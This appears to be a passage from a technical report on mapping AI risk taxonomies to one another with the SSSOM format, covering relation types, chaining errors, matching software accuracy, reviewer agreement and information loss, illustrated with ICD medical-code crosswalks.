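SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, is a table format with one link per row and a separate column for the relation. Mapping Commons, the project that maintains the format, requires four fields in *The SSSOM data model*: the subject (the source category), the predicate (the relation), the object (the target category) and a justification. Author, date and the versions of the two vocabularies are optional. The table below shows one way to record a link from IBM's "Hallucination" to OWASP's "Overreliance".

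| Field | Possible entry | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object | IBM "Hallucination"; OWASP "Overreliance" | Which categories the link joins |
| Predicate | Related match | Whether the categories are equivalent or only connected |
| Justification | Manual curation | Whether a person judged the link or software matched the names |
| Author | The mapper's name or researcher ID | Whether the mapper knew the subject, and whom to ask about an error |
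| Date | The day the mapper made the link | Whether the link is older than a later change in either taxonomy |
| Object version | 1.1 | Which edition of OWASP's list the link refers to |

Matentzoglu and colleagues use two anatomy vocabularies that both contain the term "limb" to illustrate the problem with leaving out the relation between mapped terms. A two-column table would pair the terms without showing that the vocabularies differ in the species they cover. Leaving out the version of OWASP's list could cause a similar mistake, because the 2025 edition replaced "Overreliance" with "Misinformation", which is a much better match for "Hallucination".

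The justification field records a method, such as manual curation or matching by name, but not why the mapper chose "related" over "close". That reason belongs in the optional comment field, where a sentence would save later reviewers a lot of guessing.

SSSOM also improves on NIST's dashes. A mapper who looks for a counterpart and finds none can enter the value "NoTermFound", and one who considers a particular link and rejects it can record it with the modifier "Not". If mappers use both consistently, a missing row means only that nobody has assessed the pair.

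Each row in the format relates one category to one other, so the split of MITRE's "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" would take two narrow-match rows. Neither row would show whether the two new categories together cover everything in the old one, or whether they overlap. An analyst would need to know both before adding the new counts to continue the old series. Matentzoglu and colleagues left complex expressions out of the basic format because they expected these to cause errors and make users dependent on special software. That seems reasonable for a format that people edit as spreadsheets, but the mapper has to explain such splits in a comment.

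### Reading a link backwards

Every SSSOM link has a direction, from subject to object, and only symmetric relations keep their meaning when reversed. Suppose a database has 60 incidents under MIT's "False or misleading information" subdomain and 90 in the whole "Misinformation" domain. A broad match from the subdomain to the domain correctly places all 60 in the domain. An analyst who follows the same link backwards will put all 90 in the subdomain, which is 30 too many. The correct reverse link is a narrow match, which means that 90 is only an upper limit for the subdomain.

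A two-column table contains no such warning. In the ISO/IEC 42005 crosswalk, "Monitoring and review" appears beside GOVERN 1, MEASURE 3 and MEASURE 4. A reader who starts from the ISO clause could easily conclude that a company complying with it has satisfied three parts of NIST's framework.

Examining a crosswalk in both directions while building it is still useful. Scarfone and colleagues report that this sometimes reveals relationships the mapper had missed.

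### Chaining links through "Hallucination"

IBM's page for "Hallucination", which Bagehorn and colleagues reproduce, has two entries under "Related Risks", NIST's "Confabulation" and OWASP's "Overreliance" (from version 1.1 of its list). Someone translating from NIST to OWASP might follow these links from "Confabulation" to "Hallucination" to "Overreliance". If both links mean "the same", then "Confabulation" and "Overreliance" must also be the same.

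Confabulation and overreliance aren't equivalent, because confabulation is a fault in a model's output and overreliance is a failing of the people who use it. If a chatbot invents a court case and the lawyer checks the citation and discards it, the model has confabulated but nobody has relied on it. If a programmer releases model-written code without reviewing it and the code is insecure, that is overreliance, though the model may not have stated anything false. Some incidents, such as the Air Canada case, belong in both categories.

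The relation types determine whether the false conclusion follows. In the table below, the first column gives the relation between "Confabulation" and "Hallucination", and the second gives the one from "Hallucination" to "Overreliance". The SSSOM results follow the rules in Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules*, which are more permissive than those of SKOS.

| First link | Second link | Result in SKOS | Result under SSSOM's rules |
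|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | Exact match (false) | Exact match (false) |
| Exact | Close | None | Close match (too strong) |
| Exact | Broad | None | Broad match (false) |
| Exact | Related | None | Related match (true) |
| Related | Related | None | None |

Labelling the second link "related" prevents the error. Under SKOS, no link between "Confabulation" and "Overreliance" then follows, and under SSSOM's rules it follows only that the two are related, which is harmless. The set relation "intersects with" would also work. If "Confabulation" equals "Hallucination" and "Hallucination" intersects with "Overreliance", then "Confabulation" intersects with "Overreliance", which is correct. "Close" is a poor compromise under SSSOM's rules, because the derived link would still imply that people can sometimes use the two categories interchangeably.

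IBM's heading, "Related Risks", is therefore accurate, and a reader who took the listed risks as equivalent would be mistaken. IBM stores its mappings in SSSOM files, where every link needs a relation, but the web page shows only the list. The relations can be quite weak. In a sample from IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, "Violent Crimes" is a related match for "Harmful output", while "Nonviolent Crimes" has only a "see also" link to it. Anyone who removed the relation column and treated both links as equivalences would conclude that violent and nonviolent crimes are the same. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* shows a record for "Evasion attack" that has a broad match to NIST's information security risk and several related matches, but no exact or close match.

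Each further link can increase the error in incident counts. If the chain continued to MIT's similarly named "Overreliance and unsafe use", it would misplace most NIST confabulation incidents, not just the Air Canada case.

SKOS and SSSOM also differ on chains of broad matches. Under W3C's rules for SKOS, two broad matches don't produce a third, only a weaker relation that means "broader at some distance". Mapping Commons' rules for SSSOM treat broad and narrow matches as transitive because the result will nearly always be true. The looser rule makes sense for incident counts because if every incident in A belongs in B, and every incident in B belongs in C, then every incident in A belongs in C. This assumes that B is the same category in both links, so the two crosswalks have to use the same edition of the middle taxonomy.

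No rule can determine how two categories relate from a broad match followed by a narrow one. For example, "False or misleading information" has a broad match in MIT's "Misinformation" domain, which has a narrow match in "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". The chain shows only that the two subdomains have the same parent, so they could overlap or have nothing in common.

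### Why hubs multiply errors

A hub is a taxonomy linked to many others, so that a user can translate between any two of them through it. Using a hub saves work because linking eight taxonomies to a ninth takes eight crosswalks, whereas linking all nine directly to one another takes 36, one for each pair. The other 28 pairs then depend on chains of two links. If 90% of the links are correct and errors are independent, both links will be correct in only 81% of chains.

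A single wrong link also affects more than one pair of categories. Suppose the hub category "Hallucination" has one exact match in each of the eight other taxonomies. If the match to "Overreliance" is wrong, chaining also makes "Overreliance" equivalent to the other seven matched categories. One mistake then produces eight false equivalences, seven of which nobody reviewed.

Biomedical researchers have had this problem on a large scale. *OxO2* (Harmse, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that the European Bioinformatics Institute built to connect vocabularies of diseases and observable traits. The first version held more than 830,000 mappings. It relied on cross-references that could stand for an exact, broader or narrower match, and it linked them in chains of up to three steps. A chain could therefore combine a broad match with a narrow one, and Harmse and colleagues could not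 assign a meaning to that result.

The new version applies SSSOM's 22 chaining rules and records how it derived each new link. The derivations are therefore valid, but the original links may still be wrong. Harmse and colleagues give the example of a mapper who mistakenly records "enlarged heart" as an exact match for "enlarged trigeminal ganglion", a swelling of a nerve cluster in the head. The software would then derive further links that follow logically but make no biological sense.

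The researchers still have good reason to want a hub. Someone studying enlarged hearts needs records on zebrafish, mice and humans, and each field uses its own vocabulary. A chain that finds the right records is useful even if the researcher has to discard a few wrong ones. AI risk hubs can help similarly. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026) say in *Risk Atlas Nexus* that IBM's hub, which joins nine taxonomies, allows "effective translation" between them. In their demonstration, someone planning a medical chatbot selects "Confabulation" and sees related risks from other taxonomies. Seeing "Overreliance" there would be helpful, since patients may well trust a false answer, but it would be a mistake to use the same link to relabel incidents.

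Hubs built around threats also pose a problem, because two controls that address the same threat may not be equivalent. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. A user could try to translate between any of the 300 pairs of frameworks by finding controls that address the same vulnerability. For example, an input filter and a rule that a person must approve risky actions can both reduce the damage from prompt injection, but a company that has one doesn't necessarily have the other.

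The crosswalks that a hub combines may also differ in precision. *Challenges with Semantic Mappings* describes two disease resources, one with vague cross-references and one with exact matches, and recommends keeping the best-quality mapping. Scarfone and colleagues mention another option, downgrading everything to the least informative format. Downgrading is safer for browsing, but it discards information that an analyst would need for counts.

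Anyone who publishes derived links can at least make them easy to check by labelling each one as the product of chaining or inversion and listing the links it came from, as Mapping Commons' *Inference* recommends. If a reviewer later finds an error in one of the original links, everything that depends on it can then be found and removed. Rejected links are useful too. If a mapper records that "Hallucination" is not an exact match for "Overreliance", and that "Confabulation" is an exact match for "Hallucination", software can infer that "Confabulation" is not an exact match for "Overreliance" either.

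## Finding the links and checking them

Someone building a crosswalk has to find pairs of categories that might correspond, then decide which of them do and with what relation type. Most of the evidence on how well people and software do this comes from ontology matching, a research field that looks for correspondences between structured vocabularies, or ontologies, in subjects such as anatomy. For two AI risk taxonomies, a careful procedure has seven steps:

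1. Fix the unit to be compared.
2. Collect each category's definition and examples as well as its name.
3. Propose candidate links.
4. Have two people judge the candidates independently.
5. Settle their disagreements.
6. Record the categories that have no counterpart.
7. Test the finished crosswalk for contradictions.

### Fixing the unit and collecting definitions

The unit is the level of each taxonomy that the links will connect. ICD-9-CM has one code for typhoid fever. ICD-10-CM has a heading called "Typhoid fever" with narrower codes below it, such as typhoid meningitis and typhoid pneumonia, and coders record cases under the narrower codes. *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system* (Purja Pun, Obst and colleagues, 2026) found that software often links an ICD-9-CM code like this one to the heading, because the two descriptions are similar. MIT's domain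 taxonomy presents the same choice, between domains and subdomains. A link from NIST's "Confabulation" to the domain "Misinformation" may be correct, but it is of little use to an analyst whose records have subdomain labels.

The mapper also has to decide what question to ask about each pair of categories. "Do these mean the same thing?" can be interpreted in many ways. If the crosswalk will convert incident counts, a better question is whether every incident in category A would belong in category B, and vice versa. If both are true, the categories are equal, and if only one is true, one category contains the other.

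Names alone are poor evidence for answering these questions. "Ornithosis with pneumonia" in ICD-9-CM and "Chlamydia psittaci infection" in ICD-10-CM are the same condition, though the names share no words. Two taxonomies may also both have a category called "Other", but its contents depend on what the rest of each list covers. Purja Pun and colleagues point out that "Cholera, unspecified" applies only when neither of two more specific codes does, which the name doesn't show. Example incidents also help, because two people who read a definition differently will often notice when they try to place the Air Canada case.

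### How matching software proposes links

The simplest programs compare names, looking for shared words or similar spelling. They match "email" with "E-mail", but they would also wrongly link OWASP's "Overreliance" to MIT's "Overreliance and unsafe use". Such errors are common. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) runs an annual competition in which programs match vocabularies and the organisers compare the output with an answer key. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that all four programs entered in a task on circular economy vocabularies proposed false links between terms that merely shared a word.

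Other programs also use structure, treating two categories as more likely to match if their parent categories match. This works when both hierarchies follow the same principle, but Purja Pun and colleagues warn that the ICD groups codes largely for administration and statistics, so neighbouring codes aren't always close in meaning. The problem is probably worse in AI taxonomies. IBM groups risks by where they originate and MIT by their effects, so equivalent risks can easily have unrelated parents.

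An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, which lets a program match categories that share no words. The program usually scores each pair of categories by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. *The Science Data Lake* (2026), which describes a combined database of research papers, reports a hand check of 300 links that the database's developers made this way.

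| Similarity | Links checked | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 50 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 100 | 51 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 100 | 13 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 50 | 0 |

The other 49 links in the 0.85 to 0.95 band joined categories that were related but not equivalent. A high score is therefore a good reason to examine a pair, but it isn't enough to determine the relation type. "Confabulation" and "Overreliance" might well fall in that band.

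Language models can go further because they can read two definitions and answer a question about them. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model only for links with high uncertainty, and reports that it finished in the top two overall in the OAEI's 2025 biomedical track. Purja Pun and colleagues first used a language model to write a fuller description of each code, which the program then embedded. Where the program had picked a heading, a model chose among the codes below it or rejected them all. With the fuller descriptions, the program correctly linked ornithosis to *Chlamydia psittaci* infection, a match that the plain method had not ranked in its top 100.

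### Precision, recall and F-measure

Researchers score a matching program by comparing its links with an answer key. Suppose the key for two taxonomies has ten links, and the program proposes eight, six of which are in the key.

- Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct: 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of correct links that the program found: 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60.
- The F-measure combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67.

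A program with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75 would also score 0.67 but make a different kind of error. An analyst converting counts would probably worry more about wrong links, while someone looking for related guidance would worry more about missing ones.

Recall also depends on how complete the answer key is. *The Science Data Lake* gives a recall of 0.89 for links with a similarity of at least 0.85, but the check covered only links above 0.65. Any correct pair that scored lower, as a pair with no words in common might, doesn't count as missed.

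### Simple links and complex ones

Matchers do well when each category has one equivalent in the other taxonomy and much worse otherwise. The table shows the best results in four of the OAEI's 2025 tests.

| Test | What programs had to find | Best F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Equivalent terms in mouse and human anatomy | 0.94 |
| Conference | Matching terms in small vocabularies about organising conferences | 0.65 |
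| Beyond Equivalence | Equivalent, broader, narrower and overlapping categories | 0.19, averaged over ten pairs |
| Conference, complex links | Links that combine several terms | 0 |

The Anatomy score is less impressive than it looks, because Pour and colleagues' baseline program, which links only terms with identical names, scored 0.77 and found 62% of the correct links. The Conference vocabularies are a better comparison for AI risks, because different people wrote them for overlapping purposes and words such as "delegate" have no fixed definition. On those vocabularies, the best program scored 0.65 and the baseline scored 0.53.

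The Beyond Equivalence track, new in 2025, is even closer to what a crosswalk between AI taxonomies needs. Half of its vocabulary pairs are industrial product classifications that differ greatly in granularity. In one pair, the answer key has 255 equivalences and 17,738 overlaps, so a program that found all the equivalences but none of the overlaps would have a recall of about 1%. No program averaged above 0.10 on the product classifications, and the best average was 0.13 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct links. Most OAEI tracks test only equivalence, so developers have had little reason to build for anything else, and scores may rise now that this track exists.

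A complex link joins one category to a combination of others. For example, "accepted paper" in one vocabulary may correspond to "paper that has a decision, where the decision is acceptance" in another. MITRE's split of "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" is a simpler case. *Results of CMatch in OAEI 2025* (Sousa, Lima and Trojahn, 2025) says complex links are difficult because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly and because the program has to write a logical expression as well as choose the terms. NIST's 12 risks and MIT's 24 subdomains make 288 possible pairs, but there would be about 200 million possible links if each NIST risk could correspond to any combination of subdomains.

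The zero in the table may understate the quality of some links proposed by Matcha, the only entrant, because it combined terms in a way that the required file format doesn't allow. OAEI (2025) also ran other complex tasks with a measure that gives credit for partial similarity, and the best F-measures ranged from 0.09 to 0.59. However, this measure counts simple links too, and the organisers suggest that Matcha led partly because it produced more of them. CMatch, which uses a language model, proposed very little on one task, where it had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.03.

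Good scores on simple tasks don't carry over, partly because matchers often succeed by assuming one-to-one links. *Open Ontologies* (2026) reports that one program's F-measure on Anatomy rose from 0.182 to 0.832 when its developer allowed each term only one partner. Changing the weights of the program's different clues moved the score by less than 0.004. The rule helps because most of the correct links in Anatomy are one-to-one. In a crosswalk from MIT's subdomains to its domains, the same rule would delete 17 of the 24 correct links, because each of the seven domains could keep only one.

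Scoring can hide this problem, as it did in the study of ICD mapping by Purja Pun and colleagues. Their method raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the program chose only one target for each ICD code. When the correct answer was several codes, the researchers counted any one of them as fully correct. They also compared each chapter only with its counterpart in the other version and excluded codes without a counterpart from the score. Under these rules, a program that linked "Defense Evasion" only to "Stealth" would be fully correct, even though using that link to convert counts would put every "Defense Impairment" incident in the wrong category.

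The researchers acknowledge this limit and ran a small pilot on one-to-many links. For infectious diseases in ICD-9-CM, with a similarity cut-off of 0.90, the overlap between the program's targets and the correct ones averaged 0.77, where 1 is perfect. However, the program proposed no target for 45% of the codes. The average must exclude those codes, because it could not exceed 0.55 if they were counted as zero.

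Newer language models would probably improve on many of these figures. Purja Pun and colleagues used small open models with around eight billion parameters or fewer, and the OAEI results date from 2025. Even in the OAEI results, the effect of adding a language model varied a lot. LogMap-LLM, which adds a language model to an established matcher, beat the original matcher on all five biomedical tasks when neither had training examples. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2025) entered Agent-OM, a matcher built on language-model agents, in eight tracks. It scored 0.92 on Anatomy but only 0.21 on a task about cancer terms. A better model also can't fix a test that accepts only one of three correct targets, or an answer key that experts dispute.

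### How far experts agree on links

Three evaluators made the OAEI's Conference key, taking the majority view and discussing doubtful cases at a workshop. In *Conference v2.0*, Cheatham and Hitzler (2014) checked it with a larger group. They asked 13 people who knew both ontologies and academic conferences about the 168 links in the key that at least one of the better matching programs had missed. The experts saw each pair of terms with some context and answered yes or no to whether they meant the same thing.

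A majority of the 13 experts accepted 106 of the 168 links and rejected the other 62. All 13 agreed on only nine, and 40 links split them seven to six. Cheatham and Hitzler had left out 141 easy links that every program had found, which makes the disagreement look worse than it would over the whole key. But even if the experts had accepted all of those, they would still have rejected a fifth of the key. All 15 programs scored higher when Cheatham and Hitzler removed the rejected links, so part of each program's measured error was disagreement with three people.

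The yes-or-no question probably caused some of the disagreement. "Welcome talk" and "Welcome address" had 85% support, but "Attendee" and "Delegate" had only 38%. Someone who thinks that every delegate is an attendee, but not the reverse, can't express that with a yes or a no. With the relation types described earlier, that person could have recorded "Delegate" as a narrower match for "Attendee".

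Cheatham and Hitzler also paid 40 people on a crowdsourcing site to judge the same links, at a total cost of $134.40. The workers' answers were close to the experts'. Crowdsourcing may not work for AI risks, because most people know roughly what happens at a conference, but far fewer could say whether a case of model poisoning is also a supply chain risk.

Reviewers make mistakes as well as disagreeing, and the OAEI's interactive track tests matching programs with a simulated reviewer that gives wrong answers at a set rate. On the Conference data, a program called ALIN scored 0.67 without a reviewer and 0.79 with a perfect one. With a reviewer that was wrong 20% of the time, it scored 0.64, slightly worse than with none. Most of the pairs sent for review were not real matches, so the errors produced many wrong acceptances, and only 36% of the pairs the reviewer accepted were correct.

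A second reviewer helps a great deal in checking candidate links. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are correct and each reviewer errs at random on 20% of them. One reviewer would accept 8 correct links and 18 wrong ones. Two reviewers working separately would both accept about 6 correct links and 4 wrong ones, and would disagree on 32 candidates, which they could then discuss. The gain will be smaller in practice because real errors aren't random. Two people trained in the same field, for example, may share a misconception. There is no gain if the second reviewer simply approves the first one's answers.

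The percentage of pairs on which two reviewers agree can make their links look more reliable than they are. Comparing NIST's 12 risks with the 67 in IBM's atlas gives 804 pairs, most of which are obviously unrelated. If two reviewers each accepted 20 links and had none in common, they would still agree on 764 pairs, or 95%. The links both accepted, as a share of those either accepted, is a more informative figure, and here it is zero.

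When the two reviewers discuss a disagreement, they should first check whether they read the definitions differently, and then whether a weaker relation type would satisfy both. If neither check resolves the disagreement, the crosswalk can record the split. Cheatham and Hitzler did this by giving each link a confidence equal to the share of experts who accepted it. They argue that a lack of consensus doesn't mean something has gone wrong, because some links make sense only for some uses.

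### Categories with no counterpart

OWASP's LLM list has no category that clearly corresponds to NIST's "Environmental Impacts". A program that always returns the most similar category will still propose a link, perhaps to "Unbounded consumption", since both involve heavy computing use. The mapper then has to notice that the two categories don't correspond.

Language models can reject all the candidate links, but they don't do so reliably. When Purja Pun and colleagues gave a model this option, it correctly filtered out some bad links. In other cases it linked a pouch in the wall of the appendix to a code for the same condition in the colon, or rejected a link between a specific eye infection and a broader code that covered it. Competitions have begun to test this ability. OAEI (2026) introduced a defence and security track that includes a task in which programs may answer that none of the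 candidates fits.

A published crosswalk should list its links and give the number of unmatched categories. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026), which evaluates crosswalks between 13 pairs of ontologies, aims to report how many proposed links kept their claimed strength, how many the check downgraded, and how much of the source vocabulary had no link. These figures would be easy to add to an AI risk crosswalk, and readers would learn much more from them than from the total number of links.

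### Testing for contradictions

Links that look reasonable one at a time can contradict each other. The best-known demonstration uses the UMLS Metathesaurus, which joins more than a hundred medical vocabularies by giving terms with the same meaning a common identifier, and which specialists curate by hand. In *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2011) examined three of its vocabularies: the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA), the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus (NCI) and SNOMED CT, which covers clinical terms. They turned the shared identifiers into statements of equivalence and used software to work out the consequences.

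The software checked for "unsatisfiable" categories, which nothing could belong to without contradiction. None of the three vocabularies had any on its own.

| Vocabularies joined | Links | Unsatisfiable categories | Links removed in repair | Unsatisfiable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA and NCI | 3,024 | 5,015 | 570 (19%) | 2 |
| FMA and SNOMED CT | 9,072 | 16,764 | 4,077 (45%) | 44 |
| SNOMED CT and NCI | 19,622 | 76,025 | 13,358 (68%) | 0 |

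(The paper prints 63% for the last pair, but its counts give 68%.)

One contradiction involved lymphokines, which are proteins that immune cells release. The Metathesaurus equates "Lymphokine" in FMA with "Therapeutic Lymphokine" in NCI. FMA classes lymphokines as proteins, but NCI classes therapeutic lymphokines as drugs and doesn't allow anything to be both. Calling the NCI term narrower wouldn't help, because a therapeutic lymphokine would still be both a protein and a drug. Only a weaker relation such as "related" avoids the contradiction.

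Links can also change a vocabulary's meaning without causing a contradiction. The Metathesaurus equates SNOMED CT's "Joint structure" with both "Joint" and "Set of joints" in FMA. Together, these links imply that a joint is the same as a set of joints, an equivalence that FMA doesn't contain. This violates what Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues call the conservativity principle, which is that a crosswalk should not create new relationships within either vocabulary.

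These figures don't mean that 68% of the links between SNOMED CT and NCI were wrong. The repair removed links automatically, using an estimate of how well each one fitted its surroundings. The researchers describe it as rather aggressive, and they had not yet asked medical experts to check the removals. Some contradictions came from the vocabularies themselves. For example, FMA treats the chest cavity as immaterial and the lung as material, while NCI places the lining of the lung in both, so three correct links produced a category that can have no members. Still, the problem was serious enough that OAEI (2012) used repaired versions of these mappings in its tests.

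Anyone can use a spreadsheet to check an AI risk crosswalk for conservativity by looking for two categories in one taxonomy that are both linked as exact matches to the same category in the other. Unless those two categories mean the same thing, at least one of the links has to change.

The test for unsatisfiable categories is less useful here because it relies on statements that two categories exclude each other, and lists of AI risks seldom include any. MIT's causal taxonomy is a partial exception, since it lists "intentional" and "unintentional" as alternatives. Passing the logical tests shows only that the links are compatible with each other, so an exact match between "Confabulation" and "Environmental Impacts" could pass every test if nobody had stated that the two are different.

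### IBM's tool and the accuracy of AI risk crosswalks

IBM offers software for producing such links, and its guide describes the software as experimental and semi-automatic. The user supplies two lists of risks and picks one of two methods. One uses embeddings to find similar risks, and the other uses a language model to check whether two risks might be related. The software writes the proposed links to an SSSOM file for review. The guide includes a sample script that compares a new taxonomy with nearly every other taxonomy in the hub, using both methods, and combines the proposed links.

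Both methods are better for finding candidate links than for judging them. The embedding check in *The Science Data Lake* suggests that many fairly similar pairs will be related but not equivalent, and asking a model only whether a pair is related doesn't test for equivalence. IBM rightly calls human verification "essential", but its guide doesn't specify how many people should review each link or how they should settle disagreements.

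The guide also gives no precision or recall for the tool's proposals, and NIST's ISO/IEC 42005 table gives no accuracy figures. Users of these crosswalks therefore have no measured error rate and have to reason from matching results for anatomy, conferences and disease codes. Tests on security vocabularies may provide a closer comparison. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) proposes eight vocabulary pairs for matching tests, two of them about cybersecurity. It favours pairs with few identical names, so a simple name matcher should do badly on them.

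AI risk taxonomies are small enough for people to check every possible pair of entries. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues put the possible pairs between SNOMED CT and NCI at more than 10 billion, which no team could read. NIST's list and IBM's atlas have 804. At 30 seconds a pair, one person could judge them all in under seven hours, and two people could produce an answer key within a couple of days, including time for discussion. They should do this before looking at the tool's output, because people who review only the tool's suggested links can't find the ones it missed.

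## Measuring how much a crosswalk loses

A crosswalk can pass every logical test and still lose much of the detail in the records it translates. Merging several source categories into one target category erases the distinctions between them, and splitting one source category among several targets requires information that the old records may not contain.

### Shannon entropy

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an answer before learning it. It is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. Entropy is lower when one answer is much more likely than the rest. If 99 of 100 incidents belong to the same category, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because guessing that category will nearly always be right.

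Entropy is H = −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is each category's share of incidents and Σ means summing over all categories. For example, MIT's domain for discrimination and toxicity has three subdomains. Suppose a database has 50 incidents under "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", 30 under "Exposure to toxic content" and 20 under "Unequal performance across groups" (the numbers are invented). The entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464, or about 1.49 bits, which is the information lost per incident if an analyst merges the subdomains and keeps only the domain label.

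Suppose another analyst has 100 incidents with only the domain label and wants to restore the subdomains. If each incident has three equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is log₂(3), or 1.58 bits per incident. Knowing that the usual split is 50, 30 and 20 would reduce it only to 1.49 bits. The analyst may be able to estimate totals from these proportions, but can't tell from them which subdomain each incident belongs to.

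For a whole crosswalk, one can average the loss over all incidents. If the database has 300 other incidents whose categories the mapping preserves, the average falls to 0.37 bits, even though the three merged subdomains are no easier to tell apart. Entropy also doesn't measure how much a distinction matters. Merging fatal with non-fatal injuries could lose fewer bits than merging two kinds of offensive text that nobody needs to separate.

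### The General Equivalence Mappings

The US government published the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) for translating between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM. The user guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), describes two files. The forward file has an entry for every ICD-9-CM code and lists its plausible translations in ICD-10-CM. The backward file does the same for every ICD-10-CM code, with translations in ICD-9-CM.

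Reversing one file doesn't produce the other, because each includes only those target codes that are plausible translations of a source code. Caskey, Abutahoun and colleagues (2018), in *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, report that the forward file reaches only 24% of ICD-10-CM codes and the backward file 70% of ICD-9-CM codes. A researcher who used only the forward file to list the new codes for a disease could therefore miss many of them. Fung, Richesson and colleagues (2016), in *Preparing for the ICD-10-CM Transition*, tested the files on 32 lists of codes that define conditions for clinical trials. Using both files gave better precision and recall than using the forward file alone, although the best method had an F-measure of only 0.67.

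Each row in the files has three flags, one each for approximate translations, codes with no counterpart, and codes that need several targets together. "Microscopic hematuria" (traces of blood in the urine) has three possible translations in ICD-10-CM, and any one of them is valid. "Severe sepsis with septic shock" in ICD-10-CM also has more than one target in ICD-9-CM, but a correct translation needs both "Severe sepsis" and "Septic shock". The third flag records this difference, which a plain list of links would omit.

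The guide's examples include both kinds of loss. ICD-9-CM has a code for "Stress fracture of other bone", while ICD-10-CM usually requires the specific bone, which the old code doesn't record. Although ICD-10-CM is far larger, ICD-9-CM was sometimes more detailed. It had seven codes for a primary tuberculosis infection, depending on how a laboratory had confirmed it, and ICD-10-CM has one.

CDC recommends recoding from the medical record when it is available. Otherwise the analyst needs a rule for choosing among the new codes. For example, the old code for losing both feet in an accident doesn't specify whether either amputation was complete or partial. Each foot can be either, so there are four valid pairs of new codes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The guide suggests that an analyst could always choose the partial codes and document the decision. That is better than choosing case by case, but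 the converted data will contain no complete amputations, and a reader who doesn't know the rule could mistake their absence for a fact about the patients.

### Diagnosis codes and procedure codes

*Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* (Niyirora, 2021) used entropy to find the parts of the 2015 GEMs that would cause the most trouble. One of its measures is log₂(v), where v is the number of valid translations of a code, counting codes that have to appear together as one translation.

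*Leveraging Shannon Entropy to Validate the Transition between ICD-10 and ICD-11* (Chen, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) uses an earlier measure that counts only the candidate codes, and the result can differ greatly from counting their valid combinations. The old code for pelvic evisceration, the surgical removal of organs from the pelvis, has 16 candidates, which gives 4 bits. But these form only two valid combinations, so the true uncertainty is 1 bit. The code for implanting a certain type of pacemaker also has 16 candidates, but they form 216 valid combinations, which gives 7.75 bits.

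| Bits per code | Diagnosis codes | Procedure codes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: mean | 0.30 | 3.03 |
| Forward: median | 0 | 2.58 |
| Forward: 75th percentile | 0 | 4.39 |
| Forward: maximum | 9.06 | 13.53 |
| Backward: mean | 0.07 | 0.25 |

At least three-quarters of the old diagnosis codes have a single valid translation, which keeps the mean low. The scores for the remaining codes have a long tail that reaches 9.06 bits, or more than 500 possible translations. Injuries and poisoning had the highest scores, followed by pregnancy and childbirth, so a trauma centre would learn little from the overall mean.

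The median ICD-9-CM procedure code has six valid translations. ICD-9-CM had about 4,000 procedure codes, and the separate system that replaced them has about 72,000. Each new code has seven characters, which specify details such as the body part and the surgical approach. Under the old system, coders often had no reason to record these details.

Niyirora excluded codes with no match from these averages. One such code is "Autopsy", which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services fact sheet *General Equivalence Mappings* lists as having no reasonable translation in the new procedure system. Losing a category completely therefore adds nothing to the score, and deleting a difficult link from a crosswalk would improve the score.

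The forward scores also miss mergers. If the seven tuberculosis codes all map to the same single target, each scores zero, and the loss appears only in the backward scores. The formula treats all valid translations as equally likely, which probably overstates the uncertainty where doctors see one variant far more often than the others.

For anyone counting records, the most important omission from Niyirora's averages is how often people use each code. A rare operation gets the same weight as a common one. Niyirora proposes multiplying each score by the code's share of actual cases, so that a hospital that never performs heart transplants can ignore those codes, but had no usage data to do this. Suppose a crosswalk has two source categories, one with a single target and one with four equally likely targets. The unweighted mean is 1 bit. If 90% of incidents are in the single-target category,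 the mean per incident is 0.2 bits, and if 90% are in the four-target category, it is 1.8 bits.

### Five patterns of links

Scoring codes one at a time doesn't show how the links between them form larger patterns. Boyd, Li and colleagues (2013) treated the two GEM files as a network, with codes as points and links as arrows, and found five patterns. Healthcare Innovation's *Navigating the Complex Translations from ICD-9 to ICD-10* gives the share of ICD-9-CM codes in each. The examples below only illustrate the patterns, and the researchers may have classified those codes differently.

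| Pattern | What happens | Example | Share of old codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One old code and one new code translate into each other | *Salmonella* meningitis | 28% |
| Class to subclass | One old code splits into several new ones | "Other and unspecified hyperlipidemia" becomes two codes | 12% |
| Subclass to class | Several old codes merge into one | Seven tuberculosis codes become one | 22% |
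| Convoluted | Several old and new codes share tangled links that differ by direction | Spotting in pregnancy | 36% |
| No transition | The old code has no counterpart | "Autopsy", among procedures | 1% |

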